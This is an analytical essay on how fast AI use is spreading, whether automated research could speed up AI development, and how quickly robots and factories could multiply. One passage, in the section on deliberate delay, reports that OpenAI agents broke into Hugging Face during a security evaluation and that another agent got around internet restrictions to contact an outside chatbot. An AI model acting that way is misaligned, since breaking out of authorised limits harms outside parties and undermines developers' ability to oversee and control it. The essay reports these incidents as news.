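The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. Its old question covered only use "in producing goods and services". Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening* estimated from the answers in November 2025 that the share, weighted by employment, had slipped by a percentage point to 11%, with a sharp fall at firms with more than 250 workers. The Bureau then began asking about use in any part of the business. The share of firms reporting such use rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal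 Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment*, both from August 2026. The difference between 11% and 18% mostly reflects the change of question and weighting, so it should not count as growth.

A rise of four points in eight months is fairly quick. If AI use followed the S-shaped curve of many earlier technologies, growing slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again, more than half of firms would be using it in a little over three years. Factories took decades to electrify, but electrifying a factory was a bigger change than the one measured here, which counts a firm as a user even if only one employee drafts emails with a chatbot.

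Other surveys find much higher but similarly shallow use. A National Bureau of Economic Research paper, summarised in @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026), reports a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. About 69% of the firms used AI, but 89% reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. The executives used it for an average of an hour and a half a week, and 28% never did. They expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, though 60% expected no effect at their own firm.

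Small businesses show a similar gap. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports an August 2026 survey of 2,473 owners who had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme. It found that 86% used AI, up from 56% in 2024, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. These owners had chosen to take a business course, so they are probably keener than most. MH&L's *Half of Small Business Workers Use AI* reports a survey of workers in which half used AI, but just 6% of those users were automating work with minimal human involvement. Employees exploring tools on their own drove adoption more often than managers did, which fits the AI Futures Project's description of doctors.

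ChatGPT's growth is the usual evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast. It reached 100 million users within about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor played this down in their guide, noting that a year later it apparently had only 200 million, but the slowdown did not last. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that more than 800 million people used it every week. The guide's figures on depth of use are stronger evidence of slow adoption. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on a given day. Use then rose dramatically when OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically. Some of the delay that looked like slow learning was therefore due to a badly designed menu, which a company can fix quickly.

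McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling up AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Given the history of electrification, we would expect adoption without profit, and the coding studies found a similar pattern, with far more code but only somewhat more finished software. The share would also stay flat if firms were passing their savings on to customers, or if agents were not yet good enough. Gains could even be growing at the firms that already had some, since that would not change the share.

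On balance, the figures support Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the present, in which AI use is spreading quickly but deep use and measurable gains are not. The figures are much weaker evidence about AI companies, where the AI Futures Project expects speed to matter most. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's merged code, up from low single digits before February 2025. That is Anthropic's own figure, but it suggests a large change within about 16 months, and probably few factories switched to electric motors that quickly.

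### Deliberate delay

Some delay comes from rules that governments choose to impose. Narayanan and Kapoor point to American supervision of medical devices and to the European Union's AI Act, which sets strict requirements for high-risk uses. Rules can also follow an accident. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden collapse in share prices in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators introduced new automatic trading halts. Governments can also loosen such limits. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reported that the EU had postponed its requirements for high-risk uses to December 2027 and August 2028.

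In 2026 OpenAI held back its own models after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, on hold until 28 August. In September an agent in another training run got around internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, the company then paused its other training and testing of its most capable models wherever they could use tools, and stopped running those models with tools. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ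 reports* (September 2026) said that OpenAI had dropped a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

The pauses conflict with what both sides had written. The AI Futures Project had written that no particular obstacle stops AI companies from quickly using their latest models, but OpenAI found one. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that keeping AI under control needs no technical breakthrough, but OpenAI, one of the best-equipped companies in the world, repeatedly failed to confine its own agents. The pauses did little to slow the spread of AI. The first lasted two weeks, and firms could keep using models that OpenAI had already released.

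### Disagreement about history

Better data may not settle the dispute over whether AGI will transform society. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that the dispute is largely about how technological change works, and less about the technology itself. They call people who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and trace their disagreement to three questions: whether intelligence is possible without a biological brain, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology follows over the long run.

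The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off, but thinks each new one builds on the last, so progress as a whole keeps accelerating. On that view, later technologies should spread faster, so electricity's 40-year delay is a poor guide. Narayanan and Kapoor think the delay depends on how quickly people and organisations adapt, which has not sped up in the same way. Both views fit some of the historical record.

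Fisher and Severini think those who call transformation inevitable bear the heavier burden of proof. They recall the historian Henry Adams, who extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Adams did not have a self-improving machine in mind, so his failure does not show that today's forecasts will fail too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe their essay as a statement of a worldview, and say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be entirely wrong than slightly wrong.

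## Whether AI could speed up science and invention

Automating research could affect growth for longer than automating bookkeeping, which makes accounts cheaper and so gives the economy a one-time gain. Researchers use the knowledge they produce to produce more knowledge. If AI systems did research that led to better AI systems, those systems would do more research, and growth could keep speeding up.

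Such a process depends on whether each improvement in AI adds enough research effort to make up for the greater difficulty of the next one. Most new technologies raise researchers' productivity once, at best, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by the Oxford research institute Forethought. Email, for example, made scientists more productive but did not lead to ever better email. Even a feedback loop does not always lead to runaway growth. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of computer chips, which have long run better chip-design software as they improved, without growth running away.

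### The research equation

Economists often describe research with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the stock of knowledge, and Ȧ is how much researchers add to it in a given time. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating some of each other's work. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as many discoveries, and at lower values they make less than twice as many. β measures how much harder ideas become to find as knowledge grows. If β is above zero, a constant number of researchers adds a smaller percentage to knowledge each year, so steady growth takes more researchers every year.

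For AI, A usually stands for efficiency, or how much work a system can do on a given set of chips. The ratio λ/β, called r, is then the number of times AI efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. If r is 2, twice the effort eventually makes AI four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, it makes AI only about 1.4 times as efficient. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, though that one also has its critical value at 1.)

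Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI. When their efficiency doubles, the same chips supply twice as much research effort. But with λ = 1, the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last. At r = 1.2, that is 1.78 times the work, so with twice the effort the doubling takes about 11% less time than the one before. At r = 0.7, it is 2.69 times the work, so the doubling takes about 35% more time.

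| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% more | 53 years |
| 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% less | 6.3 years |
| 2.0 | 29% less | 3.3 years |

Ten doublings make AI about a thousand times as efficient, and fairly small differences in r determine whether they take a few years or half a century. Setting λ at 1 is also optimistic, because a company could add millions of AI researchers, many of whom would probably duplicate each other's work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* is about this problem. If λ were 0.5 and r still 1.2, each doubling would take only about 6% less time than the last.

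Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of AI efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, as summarised in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, find that software has probably improved faster than research effort has grown, which would put r above 1. But experts disagree, which *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* attributes to flawed data and models. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* estimates a roughly 50% chance that better software alone could sustain acceleration. It gives higher odds for two slower feedback loops, about 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips.

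### How far a feedback loop could go

Taken literally, the equation gives infinite efficiency within a finite time whenever r is above 1. At r = 1.2, if the first doubling took six months, infinitely many doublings would fit into about four and a half years. In a simple simulation in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), fully automating software research and automating 5% of work in other sectors also produced a mathematical singularity, within six years.

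Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects AI to become infinitely capable. He also argues that even approaching infinity is harder than such models imply. They treat improvement as continuous, but in practice it comes in rounds: researchers design a system, train it, test it and use it to design the next. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If a round always takes at least a month, for example, at most twelve fit into a year, and twelve finite improvements cannot add up to an infinite one. Growth can reach infinity only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. In an example Ord takes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months and so on, with infinitely many doublings after four years.

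Generation times probably cannot shrink below some minimum, because training a large model can take months and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth will speed up while AI takes over more of the research, settle at a fast but constant percentage rate once the rounds cannot get any shorter, and finally level off. This is less dramatic than a singularity, but it might not feel that way, since progress ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, would bring a decade's worth of advances each year. His argument also implies that a value of r above 1 this year does not show that growth will keep accelerating.

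*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, published by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports a more concrete estimate. In March 2025 Davidson thought that automating AI research would most likely produce three years of AI progress in one, and that as many as ten were possible. The number of AI systems that a given set of chips can run has more than tripled each year, so three years' progress would turn 10 million AI workers into about 270 million.

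If only the amount of effort mattered, enough first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, a leading researcher behind OpenAI's early GPT models. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats this as implausible and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done on those tasks with a given amount of computing. A model that includes only efficiency could underestimate an intelligence explosion, since smarter systems might make discoveries that no number of weaker ones could. It could also overestimate one if AI became ever more efficient at the tasks it already did while people still had to do the rest.

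### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument from AI to science and technology in general. They claim that if AI development continues without an agreement to slow down, a century's worth of technological progress will more likely than not happen in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the events of the past century running ten times as fast from 1925. People would have landed on the Moon in 1929, and the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

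MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the growth of human and AI research effort. Human effort rises by about 4% a year. Companies multiply the computing power available for running AI by about 2.5 each year, and a given amount of computing does about ten times as much work each year, so total AI effort grows about 25-fold a year. Even if AI effort is negligible today, it would catch up with human effort at these rates, and they think this will probably happen within two decades. After that, total research effort would grow at roughly the rate of AI effort.

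They then use an equation like the one above to calculate how much research effort it would take to make a century of progress in a decade. They conclude that effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or nearly double every year. Ten times the effort would not be enough, because researchers duplicate work and ideas get harder to find. Allowing for slow experiments and scarce equipment, they raise the requirement to 10,000-fold. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about 10 million-fold over the decade. In their aggressive scenario, it grows 100 trillion-fold.

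These margins are enormous, but they depend on building chips and power stations as well as on trends in software. The conservative scenario assumes that power shortages stop training runs from growing, but that the computing power used to run AI still increases 1,000-fold. Both could hold at once because companies can spread the running of models over many sites more easily than a single training run. Without that 1,000-fold increase, AI effort would rise 10,000-fold, which only just meets the requirement.

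Adjusting for experiments by requiring ten times as much thinking works only if thinking can replace experiments. If it cannot, the bottleneck formula from the discussion of automated tasks applies, at least roughly. If a tenth of research were work that nobody could speed up, unlimited thinking would make research at most ten times as fast, fitting a century of research into a decade.

MacAskill and Moorhouse have three replies. First, the pace of progress is an average, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology could make up for slow fields. Second, AI could put the equivalent of millions of years of human work into designing each experiment and analysing the results. Third, AI systems could be better suited to science than human brains, which did not evolve for it. The second reply seems the most useful for fields that people care about. If better design raised the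 success rate of drug candidates from one in ten to one in three, each approved drug would need 70% fewer candidates in trials, even if no trial got shorter. The first reply may satisfy the definition of "a century of progress" but disappoint most people if they get a century of progress in mathematics and only ten years of progress in medicine.

### Harder ideas and scarce computing power

The standard evidence that ideas get harder to find is a 2020 paper by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the finding that steady progress has taken ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors.

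This shows that β is above zero, not that r is below 1, though it is often presented as an argument against an explosion. In semiconductors, for example, investment rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011 while the computing power of a chip rose a million-fold, according to 80,000 Hours. That is about four doublings of investment and 20 of performance, so r was close to 5 even though chips kept getting harder to improve. Bloom's evidence does rule out lasting acceleration from a fixed number of human researchers, but it leaves open what would happen if better technology supplied more researchers.

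Computing power is a more direct obstacle. AI systems doing research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the possibility that more thinking can't easily make up for a lack of experiments, in which case adding AI researchers without adding chips would soon leave them waiting to run experiments. This limit could matter a lot because, according to an estimate reported by Cunningham and colleagues, experiments took about 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024, and final training runs took only about 10%.

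Eth and Davidson think fixed computing power would slow progress but might not stop an intelligence explosion, because better algorithms have also reduced the computing needed for experiments and training runs. If an experiment takes half the computing it used to, the same chips can run twice as many. This works as long as small experiments are informative about large models. If researchers had to test their ideas at full scale, and the models kept growing, the savings would disappear. Economists have tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for chips by looking at changes in the relative prices of the two, but the results were inconclusive.

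### Whether the loop can sustain itself today

Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to check the feedback loop against current data. They ask whether AI is already good enough at research for progress to keep accelerating without more human staff or computing power. For that to happen, the product of three numbers must exceed 1.

The first is the return to research, which corresponds to r. AI algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and companies' research inputs also roughly triple, so the paper sets it at 1. The second is how much more capable AI becomes when algorithms improve. The paper measures this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests, and uses a value of 6.5, which means that doubling efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. The third is how much research productivity rises when the score goes up by one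 point. For the product of the three to reach 1, that rise would have to be at least 15%, since 1 × 6.5 × 0.154 is about 1.

Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of how much AI speeds up their work to estimate that it has been around 9% since AI coding agents appeared. The product is then about 0.6, so AI is speeding up its own development, but not enough for the acceleration to sustain itself. They add that the 9% figure seems to be rising and that their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

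The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If algorithms improved tenfold a year, as one cited study found when it counted every stage of development, the same arithmetic would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already be strong enough. However, OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that went to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Research inputs may therefore be growing much faster than threefold, which would lower the return to research and raise the threshold. The estimate also relies on self-reported productivity, and people can misjudge how much time a tool saves them.

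Even if the product exceeded 1, the acceleration might be narrow or short. Suppose a training run uses half its computing on a step that AI is good at improving and half on a step that it isn't. Cutting the first step's computing to zero would double overall efficiency, but progress would then stall until AI could improve the second. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also expect AI to advance fastest on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which include optimising algorithms but exclude much of the work in the ordinary economy.

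### AI-led research in 2026

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic published an index showing that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress.

These results are consistent with each other. Under the bottleneck formula, if AI did 26% of research tasks infinitely fast and people did the rest as before, research would run only about 1.35 times as fast. If everyone freed by AI moved to the remaining tasks, the limit would be about 1.8 times. Doubling the speed of research would take more automation than Anthropic reports, or some effect the formula leaves out. If the ratings are sound, the jump from under 1% to 26% in six months matters more for the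 future than the lack of a doubling.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), by Kirgis and colleagues, describes a stricter test. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. A second run on one of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and the original authors might be strict judges of rival attempts. Still, the agents succeeded at the parts of research with clear criteria and failed at the parts that required judging the quality of the work.

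Company tests show a similar split. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. The evidence on choosing research questions is mixed. In one 2025 study, evaluators rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones, while a 2026 study found weaknesses in AI's research taste and execution.

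The clearest successes are in mathematics, including the OpenAI manuscripts with proofs in Lean. Computer-checked proofs remove most of the reviewing problem that slowed the software company described earlier, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement matches what mathematicians meant and decide whether the theorem is worth knowing. Outside mathematics, most of the evidence is about the quantity of work. 80,000 Hours cites a study in which scientists who used AI in 2024 wrote about 30% more papers than similar scientists who did not, with no loss of quality, but the number of papers is a poor measure of discovery, just as the number of pull requests is a poor measure of finished software.

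### Fields that need a laboratory

Mathematics, theoretical computer science and parts of economics need little more than reasoning, and researchers can often check a result immediately. If AI increased the supply of good reasoning, progress in these fields could speed up almost in proportion. AI research is similar but needs large amounts of computing, and a training run can take months. Much of modern biology depends on growing cells, and clinical medicine depends on following patients for years. High-energy physics needs accelerators, which governments have to fund and engineers have to build.

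Simulation can replace some of a field's experiments. AlphaFold predicts protein structures, which biologists used to work out one at a time in the laboratory. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that its predictions in some ways match millions of researcher-years of experiments. But AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had spent decades determining by experiment, and it probably could not have worked without them. AI will probably replace experiments fastest where there is already plenty of good data.

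The same AI could bring a hundred years of progress to some fields and twenty to others. The slower fields matter most for the larger hopes about energy, medicine and spaceflight, because those technologies have to work in the physical world.

### How hard particular technologies are

In *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (Epoch AI, July 2026), Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho argue that debates about AGI have mostly ignored this difficulty. Their example is the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects a population of superhuman AI agents to develop technologies such as near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Her forecast combines two claims, that AI improves very quickly once it automates AI research and that AI that capable can then invent almost anything within a few years. Denain and Ho find the first claim quite plausible but think hardly anyone has examined the second,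 although a nuclear weapon is obviously harder to develop than an axe.

They propose to study one technology at a time, in three steps:

1. Pick a technology and define it precisely, for example a probe that can land in another star system, build copies of itself from local material and send them onward.
2. State what AI can do. One might assume that each AI system can replace a remote worker and runs on a single high-end chip, then specify how many there are, how fast they think and what machines they control.
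3. Estimate how long these systems would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Denain and Ho answer the objection that people have already done this by arguing that most existing work estimates economic growth. Knowing that AGI would raise world output a hundredfold would not tell someone whether humans had reached other stars. Comparisons with nature, such as fruit flies that double their numbers in days, show that physical things can multiply quickly, but not that AI-run industry would. The closest precedent is exploratory engineering, in which people work out a detailed route to a technology that nobody can build yet, but it rarely includes explicit assumptions about AI.

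Others object that the future is too uncertain for such studies. In response, Denain and Ho cite the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. They also cite Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years early. They admit that they chose successes and that a full list of attempts might look worse. Their examples also support only part of the proposal. Tsiolkovsky established that spaceflight was possible, but he could not have used his equation to predict that it would take 41 years, and the third step requires that kind of estimate.

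The last objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Denain and Ho suggest starting with something easier to imagine, such as a billion AI systems that each match the best human experts at nearly all mental work. If those systems could build a technology within a few years, smarter ones could too. If they probably could not, people who expect the technology soon would have to explain which further ability would make it possible. A negative answer is weaker evidence about superintelligence than a positive one, though, because a smarter system might find a route that a billion experts had missed.

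## Whether machines could multiply physical production

A billion AI experts could produce many designs, but people or machines would still have to mine the copper, pour the concrete and assemble the parts. To keep up with faster research, physical production would therefore need its own feedback loop. In an industrial explosion, automated factories and robots would build more factories and robots, which would build still more.

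### Why labour limits physical growth

A country that doubled its factories next year could not staff the new ones. Damon Binder, a physicist by training and a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that this shortage of workers is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. He says workers are the one input that industry cannot manufacture. A person takes about 20 years to raise and train, however rich the country is.

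Robots that could do all the work would remove this limit. Factories could then produce the workers for the next factories, and an economy that doubled its buildings, machines and robots together would double its output without new inventions, because a second identical factory is no harder to build than the first until materials or energy run short. In software, each improvement in AI is harder to find than the last. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, therefore consider the case for a self-reinforcing process stronger in physical industry than in software.

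Some economists who expect little from current AI might accept this reasoning, because it concerns full automation. Trammell and Korinek find that automating production alone, so that machines can replicate themselves, would dramatically raise the growth rate, while automating research alone might not. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, also treat a workforce that can expand like capital as central to the case for explosive growth, which they weigh against nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks.

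### Three stages and two rough estimates

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. For example, people on a building site might wear cameras and microphones, and AI would advise each of them and plan the whole project. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would become twice as productive and organisations three times as productive, and the number of manual workers would double as office jobs disappeared.

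The threefold gain from better organisation looks high. In Part 3 of his series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder reports that a factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces only about 50% more from the same inputs than the average one. He attributes about a third of the variation between factories to things AI could plausibly supply, such as good management.

In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. A network of mines, foundries, chip plants and assembly lines would together reproduce itself, each making parts for the others, so no single robot would need to copy itself. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build larger things. Small machines can work faster for their size, and rats, whose brains and bodies are capable of complicated behaviour, can double their numbers in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the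 number of machines might eventually double in days or weeks. Denain and Ho's objection to comparisons with nature applies here too.

They make two estimates of how fast robots would multiply at the start of the second stage. The first divides the value of manufacturing's buildings and equipment by the value the sector adds each year. They cite the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles US GDP, for 2022 figures of $5.4 billion of capital and $2.6 billion of value added. At that ratio, the capital could reproduce itself in about two years. They must mean trillions, since Binder's total for private equipment and structures, from the same agency's data, is about $27 trillion. The slip does not change the ratio. They then assume that AI management would make factories two to four times as productive, which cuts the doubling time to roughly a year or less.

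Value added covers only what manufacturers add to the materials and power they buy. A self-copying economy would also need mines and power stations, which require far more capital for each dollar they earn, so this estimate is probably too short.

The second estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the speed would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would earn back its price in five months. Davidson and Hadshar lengthen this to one or two years because new factories take time and money to build, then shorten it to about a year because AI would cut the cost of designing and managing production. They give this method less weight. It also values robots' work at human wages, which would fall as robots became plentiful.

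Davidson and Hadshar describe their work as a rough research note. In the main text, they estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, while the appendix ends with an estimate of "a few years". The world's robot count most recently took six years to double, so even the slower estimate would be a large change.

### Binder's calculation

Binder accounts for the missing mines and power stations by counting what every industry buys from every other. He uses input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. An entry might record how many cents' worth of electricity go into a dollar's worth of aluminium. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and Binder could match 398 of them for the calculation. Other tables record how much equipment each industry holds and how fast it wears out.

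The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can grow. With one product that serves as both material and machine, the rate is:

g = (1 − a − d) / k

Here a is the share of output that production uses up, d is the share that replaces worn-out machines, and k is how much machinery it takes to produce one unit a year. With illustrative values of 0.5 for a, 0.05 for d and 0.8 for k, g is about 0.56, and output doubles every 1.2 years. With hundreds of products, a, d and k become tables, and the calculation also finds the mix of industries that grows fastest. In Binder's result, construction rises from about 5% of output to 20% and machinery from 1% to 17%, while restaurants and shops nearly vanish.

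In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder adds his assumptions one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, and each row includes the assumptions in the rows above it.

| Assumption | Plants run as they do today | Plants run day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and computers replace workers at a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 |
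| Construction and delivery take time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The cost of labour matters fairly little on Binder's central figures. He assumes a robot body that costs $30,000, about the price of a car. Working day and night at $30 an hour, it would pay for itself in six weeks. He also assumes that one AI server can replace more than a hundred workers, though plausible values for the brain's computing power, on which this depends, span a factor of 10,000. In his article he writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not significantly affect growth, but in his own series that increase lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 years to 2.1 if plants run as they do today.

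As ores get poorer, Binder expects mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc to need two to three times as much equipment per tonne over the first several doublings. This barely changes the growth rate because mining is only about 1% of output. Oil is a bigger obstacle, since building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining reserves. An economy that ran entirely on solar panels, with batteries to store four hours of power, would double every 1.5 years, not counting construction delays. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed.

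The last row depends on how much output owners choose to reinvest rather than on engineering. If they reinvested half, Binder's economy would double every 20 months. By the same proportion, if they reinvested a fifth, it would double roughly every four years. That is about 18% a year, far above anything in the past but below the 30% that counts as explosive growth. Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment well above half, because a country that consumed less would soon have much more industry than its rivals.

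Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP because prices would change too much. Baumol's cost disease could make GDP grow far more slowly than the output of goods.

### Faster methods and slower beginnings

Today's factories suit an economy in which workers are expensive. In Part 3 of the series, Binder removes offices, driver's cabs and payroll departments from his model, since only human staff need them. He also allows older production methods. A steel mill from 1947 used more workers and less machinery than a modern one, which would be an advantage if robots were cheap. By his calculation, the maximum growth rate of the US economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies bought more and more machines to save labour. With these changes, his central estimate for the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

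Delays matter more when growth is this fast. If a new factory takes time τ to start producing, the growth rate g satisfies g = b·e^(−gτ), where b is the growth rate without the delay. At b = 0.8 a year, a half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 10 months to 14. If better technology raised b tenfold, output would double in about a month without delays, but in three and a half months with the half-year delay. Binder's shortest delays also assume that AI eliminates all the time spent on permits and other regulation.

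Growth would not begin at the maximum rate either. Today's economy makes many consumer goods and few machine tools, so it would have to reorganise first. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years to double and two more years to double again. The number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years. During this transition, investors would compete for machinery and construction workers, prices of physical goods would rise, and factories might employ more people than before.

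### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is how long an energy source takes to produce the energy needed to build it. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and yields 10 megajoules a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that ran on such panels could not keep growing faster than one-tenth per day, even if nothing else limited it, because the panels could not supply the energy to build more panels any faster. The shortest possible doubling time is about 0.7 times the payback time, or about a week in this example.

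Today's solar panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Most of their material helps them survive outdoors for decades, which would be wasteful in an economy that doubled every few months. A panel would produce power for 25 years, but after the first two or three its output would be a negligible share of the supply.

Binder has designed a solar power system to last one year and use as little material as possible. Robots would unroll a thin plastic film on the ground and fix it in place with steel staples. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a crystalline material that absorbs sunlight well, and weighs about 100 grams per square metre including the staples, against roughly 10 kilograms for an ordinary glass panel. The system would store power for the night in batteries that work by rusting iron and reversing the process, and aluminium cables would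 carry power up to 1,000 kilometres.

This system would generate as much energy as it took to build in about ten days. Binder finds that it could double in about 16 days at best, after including the factories that make it and the time that materials spend in production. Delays of up to 12 days at every step in the supply chain would lengthen that to at most a month.

Parts of the design are unproven, including its battery catalyst, which has run for only hundreds of hours and would have to last a year. Known reserves of caesium and iodine would run out before such systems supplied 100 trillion watts, about five times the world's present energy use. However, seawater contains a great deal of iodine, and other designs might not need caesium.

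Even a perfect energy supply would not make the whole economy double in weeks. When Binder made energy free in his model of present-day methods, the maximum growth rate rose only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because steel and machine tools then limited growth. He also thinks robots, vehicles and chips could hold growth back more than energy does, since they need long supply chains and are harder to analyse from basic physics. The 16-day limit applies to only one part of the economy, and the rest would probably be slower.

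### How many robots industry can make

The calculations above describe an economy that already has plenty of robots. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) examined how quickly today's industry could produce the first large batches.

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Recent doubling time of production |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
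| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

On average, robot production doubles about every three years. Production of humanoids is growing fastest, but from a tiny base, and most buyers want them for research or publicity. Production of robotic arms, which do much of the automated work in factories, is growing slowest.

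Precision gears are the tightest limit on humanoid production. An electric motor spins fast but with little force, and gears called reducers convert this into the slow, strong movement that a knee or shoulder needs. Factories make about 3 million of one important type of reducer a year, and each humanoid needs six, so current output is enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if all of it went to them. That is about 30 times the present number. Robots with dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers. Gear factories do not need the extreme precision of chip plants, though, and Denain and Rivière think output could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged.

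To estimate the effect of a surge, they looked at wars. American fighter plane production was growing by 25% a year before the Second World War, then nearly tripled each year. Synthetic rubber took four years to become an industry, even with massive government funding. In the most comparable cases, the factor by which production grew each year became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. For established types of robots, this suggests doubling times of 10 to 16 months.

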